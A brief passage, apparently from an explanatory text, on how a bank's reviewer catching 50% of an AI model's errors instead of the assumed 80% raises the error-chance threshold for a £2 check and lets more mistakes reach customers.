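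They also measure the share of errors he catches, which the bank needs for the checking rule. If he catches 50% rather than the 80% the bank assumed, a check is worth £2 only when the chance of error is above 4%, and more of the assistant's mistakes will reach customers than the bank planned for.
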